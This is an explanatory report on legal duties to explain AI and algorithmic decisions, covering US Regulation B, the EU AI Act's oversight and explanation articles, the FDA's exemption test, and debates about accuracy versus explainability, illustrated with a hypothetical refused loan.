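In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Answers such as "you did not reach the qualifying score" are not specific enough under Regulation B, which implements the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, explained how this applies to opaque models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022).

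The reasons must be the main factors the lender actually scored, even if they make little sense to the applicant. The official interpretation of the regulation gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In this respect the American duty is narrower than the European one, which covers how the system used her data. If the true reason is missing from the checklist on a standard form, the lender can't just tick the nearest match.

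The circular concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. It also warned that software that estimates the reasons for an opaque model's decisions after the event produces approximations. The lender must be able to check that these are accurate, which may be impossible for some models.

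The CFPB has since withdrawn this guidance, in a notice dated 12 May 2025 according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry for the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have a duty to give specific reasons. But lenders and applicants no longer have the regulator's explicit statement that a model's opacity does not excuse a lender from that duty. A court would now have to reach that conclusion from the underlying rules, which is not difficult because the Act makes no exception to the duty for complicated models.

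### Explaining a decision that a person made with AI advice

The GDPR's right covers decisions that are automated, or that depend so heavily on a score that the score is in effect the decision. It may not help an applicant whose loan officer considered the AI's advice carefully and then followed it. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission, addresses this case. It applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if the system did not decide alone. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

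The law firm Taylor Wessing lists AI that evaluates people's credit ratings as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the article may have little practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That seems right for a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, since the SCHUFA ruling already covers those applicants. But Article 86 could matter more where staff actually decide, as they do in most of the workplaces in the earlier sections.

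The weakness of this duty is that it falls on the organisation that uses the AI, which may have bought the system and know little about it. Such a lender can truthfully report that the AI recommended refusal and that an officer agreed. The courts have not yet settled whether this counts as a clear explanation of the decision's "main elements".

### Keeping someone able to disagree

The AI Act's rules on human oversight divide the work between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, the supplier has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

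1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
5. stop it safely

*Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Beebe, the Californian nurse, thought she lacked authority when she disagreed with a sepsis alert. If a European hospital made its nurses responsible for overseeing a high-risk alert system, a rule that they may never ignore an alert would be hard to reconcile with these articles.

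Neither article guarantees the overseer a reason for each recommendation. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available", so a system with unexplained output could comply if its users know how to read that output and when to distrust it. Article 14 also warns against relying on the system too much but does not mention overriding it too often, which was the more common mistake among the radiologists, merchants and judges in the earlier sections.

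For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The requirement resembles the double reading of mammograms, but the article has no rule for cases where the two people disagree.

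The oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
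| AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The examples in the first row come from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so its date is less clear, but it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules that define this category are among those postponed. Until those rules apply, an applicant in the EU can rely on the GDPR with more confidence than on Article 86.

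### One refused loan

Suppose Maria applies for a loan of €8,000. The lender buys a score from an agency, which gives her 41 out of 100 and supplies no reasons. The lender's cut-off is 50. The loan officer would have approved Maria because she has just moved from a temporary job to a permanent one, but he can't tell whether the score reflects this. He follows the score and refuses the loan. The table shows what each of the rules below would require if it applied, though no single loan would fall under all of them.

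| Rule | What the lender or agency must provide | What a bare score of 41 leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the score is decisive | Which of Maria's data the system used, and how | Everything except the result |
| Regulation B (US) | The principal factors actually scored | All of them, and "score too low" is not acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Why the main element, the score, was low |
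| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | An officer who can interpret the score and override it | Whether the score already includes her new job |

The lender can't fill in the last column by asking the officer, because the officer's own reasons favoured approval. If he writes that Maria's income is too uncertain, he is inventing a justification for a result he doesn't understand. The letter might satisfy Maria, but it would be inaccurate unless uncertain income was one of the factors that lowered her score.

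Now suppose the agency reruns its model with one change at a time. With a permanent job, Maria scores 56. With €2,000 less debt instead, she scores 52. The agency could give Maria either result or both. The officer also learns from them that the agency's record of her job is out of date and that the correct record would have put her above the cut-off. An explanation the law requires for the applicant can therefore give the officer what he needs to decide whether to override.

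If the agency refuses to rerun the model, the SCHUFA ruling gives Maria a claim against the agency itself, provided the lender draws strongly on its scores. The officer has no such claim, because the GDPR gives the right to the person the data describes. For the officer to get reasons, the lender would have to include access to them in its contract with the agency.

### What it costs to use rules that customers can understand

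A company could avoid opacity by using only rules simple enough to explain to its customers. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimated how much profit a company would lose by doing this. Each rule in the study is a short sentence built from a few conditions, such as having bought nothing for 30 days and living in Chicago. The sentence must state the whole rule, so the explanation always matches the rule the company uses.

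Zhang used an experiment in which a retailer of durable goods mailed a $10 discount to randomly chosen households and recorded sales in December 2003. The data covered 176,961 households. Because the discount was assigned at random, Zhang could estimate the profit from different rules for choosing recipients. The best black-box method, which used neural networks, earned the most. The best one-sentence rule with three conditions earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer. Compared with mailing the discount to everyone, the simple rule earned 38 cents more per customer and the black box 61 cents more, so the simple rule achieved about 62% of the black box's gain.

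The winning sentence selected people who had spent heavily at Christmas but not in spring over the past two years, or who had spent relatively little in the previous holiday promotion. A customer can check whether it applies to her, though she may still wonder why a company would choose that combination. Zhang also found that a company does better by searching the data directly for the most profitable sentence than by training a black-box model and then approximating it with a sentence.

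Zhang then compared the cost with the risk of a fine. For ten million customers, 23 cents each comes to $2.3 million a month. If the fine is $20 million and the chance of enforcement is 10%, the expected penalty is $2 million, so a company that cared only about profit might break the rules. With the same fine, complying would be cheaper if the chance of enforcement were above 11.5%.

This comparison probably overstates the law's cost. The GDPR's right to an explanation concerns decisions with significant effects, and a missing $10 discount is unlikely to qualify. The CJEU also did not require a decision rule to fit in a sentence. A lender can keep its complex model and tell applicants what would have changed the result. It would then pay to produce and check explanations but keep the extra accuracy. The 7.5% is better read as the cost of giving up complex models altogether at one retailer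 over 20 years ago. Zhang's estimate also leaves out the possibility that staff might overrule a simple rule more often, as at Tapestry.

### The FDA's test of independent review

American medical regulation is stricter for opaque software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so it is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends a plain description of the software's logic and the data behind it. Clinicians also need time to use this information, so software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

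Software that fails the test can still be legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device, and the manufacturer may have to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. The three tools at Urbanside could not have qualified for the exemption even with full explanations, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

For Hart, the nurse in Henderson, the test would have been whether a clinician could see what the sepsis alert was based on and had time to look. Under the AI Act, the standard is whether the overseer can interpret and override the output. A nurse who can override an alert might meet that standard without being able to see the patient data behind the alert.

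### Whether proven accuracy can replace an explanation

The FDA's approach accepts that a tool nobody can explain may be good enough to use if there is evidence that it works. The philosopher Alex John London defends this position for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because patients got better. Many persuasive theories about why a treatment should work have also turned out to be wrong. London concludes that insisting that tools be explainable could deprive patients of more accurate ones for the sake of explanations that may be false. In his view, regulators should demand careful evidence that a tool is accurate for a specific task and restrict it to that task.

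In the apartment and innovation-contest experiments, explanations made people worse at catching errors, which supports London on one point. But a well-known case from the 1990s, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, shows that accuracy alone can mislead. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A readable model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had given those patients intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that kept asthma patients alive. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned this pattern or similar ones without anyone being able to see them.

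A test against past records would not have caught this, because the prediction about asthma was accurate in those records. London can reply that the hospital should have tested what happens when doctors act on the predictions. The evidence for aspirin comes from measuring what happens to people who take it, and a randomised trial such as MASAI provides similar evidence for a screening programme. But a trial of the pneumonia model might have revealed the problem only after asthma patients had died, while someone reading the rule could see it beforehand.

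London's argument is weaker for loans. A lender can't establish how accurate its model is for refused applicants, the people who want an explanation, because it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid. These applicants' interests also differ from the lender's more than a patient's interests differ from a doctor's.

Explanations serve purposes in lending that accuracy can't. According to the CFPB circular, they help applicants correct mistaken information and learn how to improve their credit, and lenders who know they must give reasons have less freedom to discriminate. Even if a model is right about 95% of applicants, Maria can't tell from that figure whether the agency has her job wrong. Chan's finding that people avoid explanations that could cost them money suggests why preventing discrimination requires a legal duty to explain. The CJEU similarly reasoned that the right to contest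 a decision is worth little to someone who can't find out what the decision was based on.

An accurate explanation does not prove that a decision was good either. Maria might learn that the agency gave her a lower score because of her postcode, but the postcode might predict default poorly or act as a proxy for her ethnic background. The explanation gives her grounds to object, but someone still has to test the model to find out whether either problem exists.

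### Whether people can do what oversight rules expect

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies assume abilities people don't have. Green compared the expectations in 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. People often fail to recognise bad recommendations, and their overrides can make decisions worse. Green therefore argues that the policies fail to protect the public and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because governments can point to a human who is supposed to catch the errors. That person can then take the blame for a system they had no real power to correct.

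Article 14 is open to this criticism. It requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but being aware of the bias does not mean being able to resist it. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had prepared for their task and still misused the AI's predictions. Article 14 also gives overseers the hardest part of the job, since oversight is partly meant to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other safeguards.

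Defenders of the Act can point out that it includes other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists them as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act therefore does not rely on human oversight alone, unlike some of the policies Green criticises.

The evidence on overrides is also more mixed than Green suggests, because some bail judges and loan evaluators improved on the algorithm's recommendations. People can oversee a system well under some conditions, but the Act does not require organisations to show that they have created those conditions.

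Another reply is that a human overseer can be useful without predicting better than the AI. If Maria phones the lender with her new contract, the officer only needs to read it and correct the file. The GDPR's right to contest a decision would be meaningless if nobody heard her point of view. This reply is strong when the person affected can bring new facts. It is weaker for a patient who doesn't know that an AI influenced her treatment, or for a defendant whose bail hearing lasts five minutes.

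Green proposes that institutions take over the burden that the rules now place on individual overseers. Under this proposal, as summarised in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an algorithm and submit this to democratic review and approval. Green would also require evidence that the planned form of oversight works before anyone relies on it. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides and using patterns of disagreement to improve the system, the rules and staff training, which is a more modest step that any company could take now.

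To meet Green's standard, Maria's lender would have to show that officers who overrule the score approve more people who go on to repay, without approving many more who default. A large bank might manage this in a year or two, but a small lender with a few dozen disputes a month might never have enough cases. It could pool its records with other lenders that use the same score, or ask the agency to run the test for all of them.
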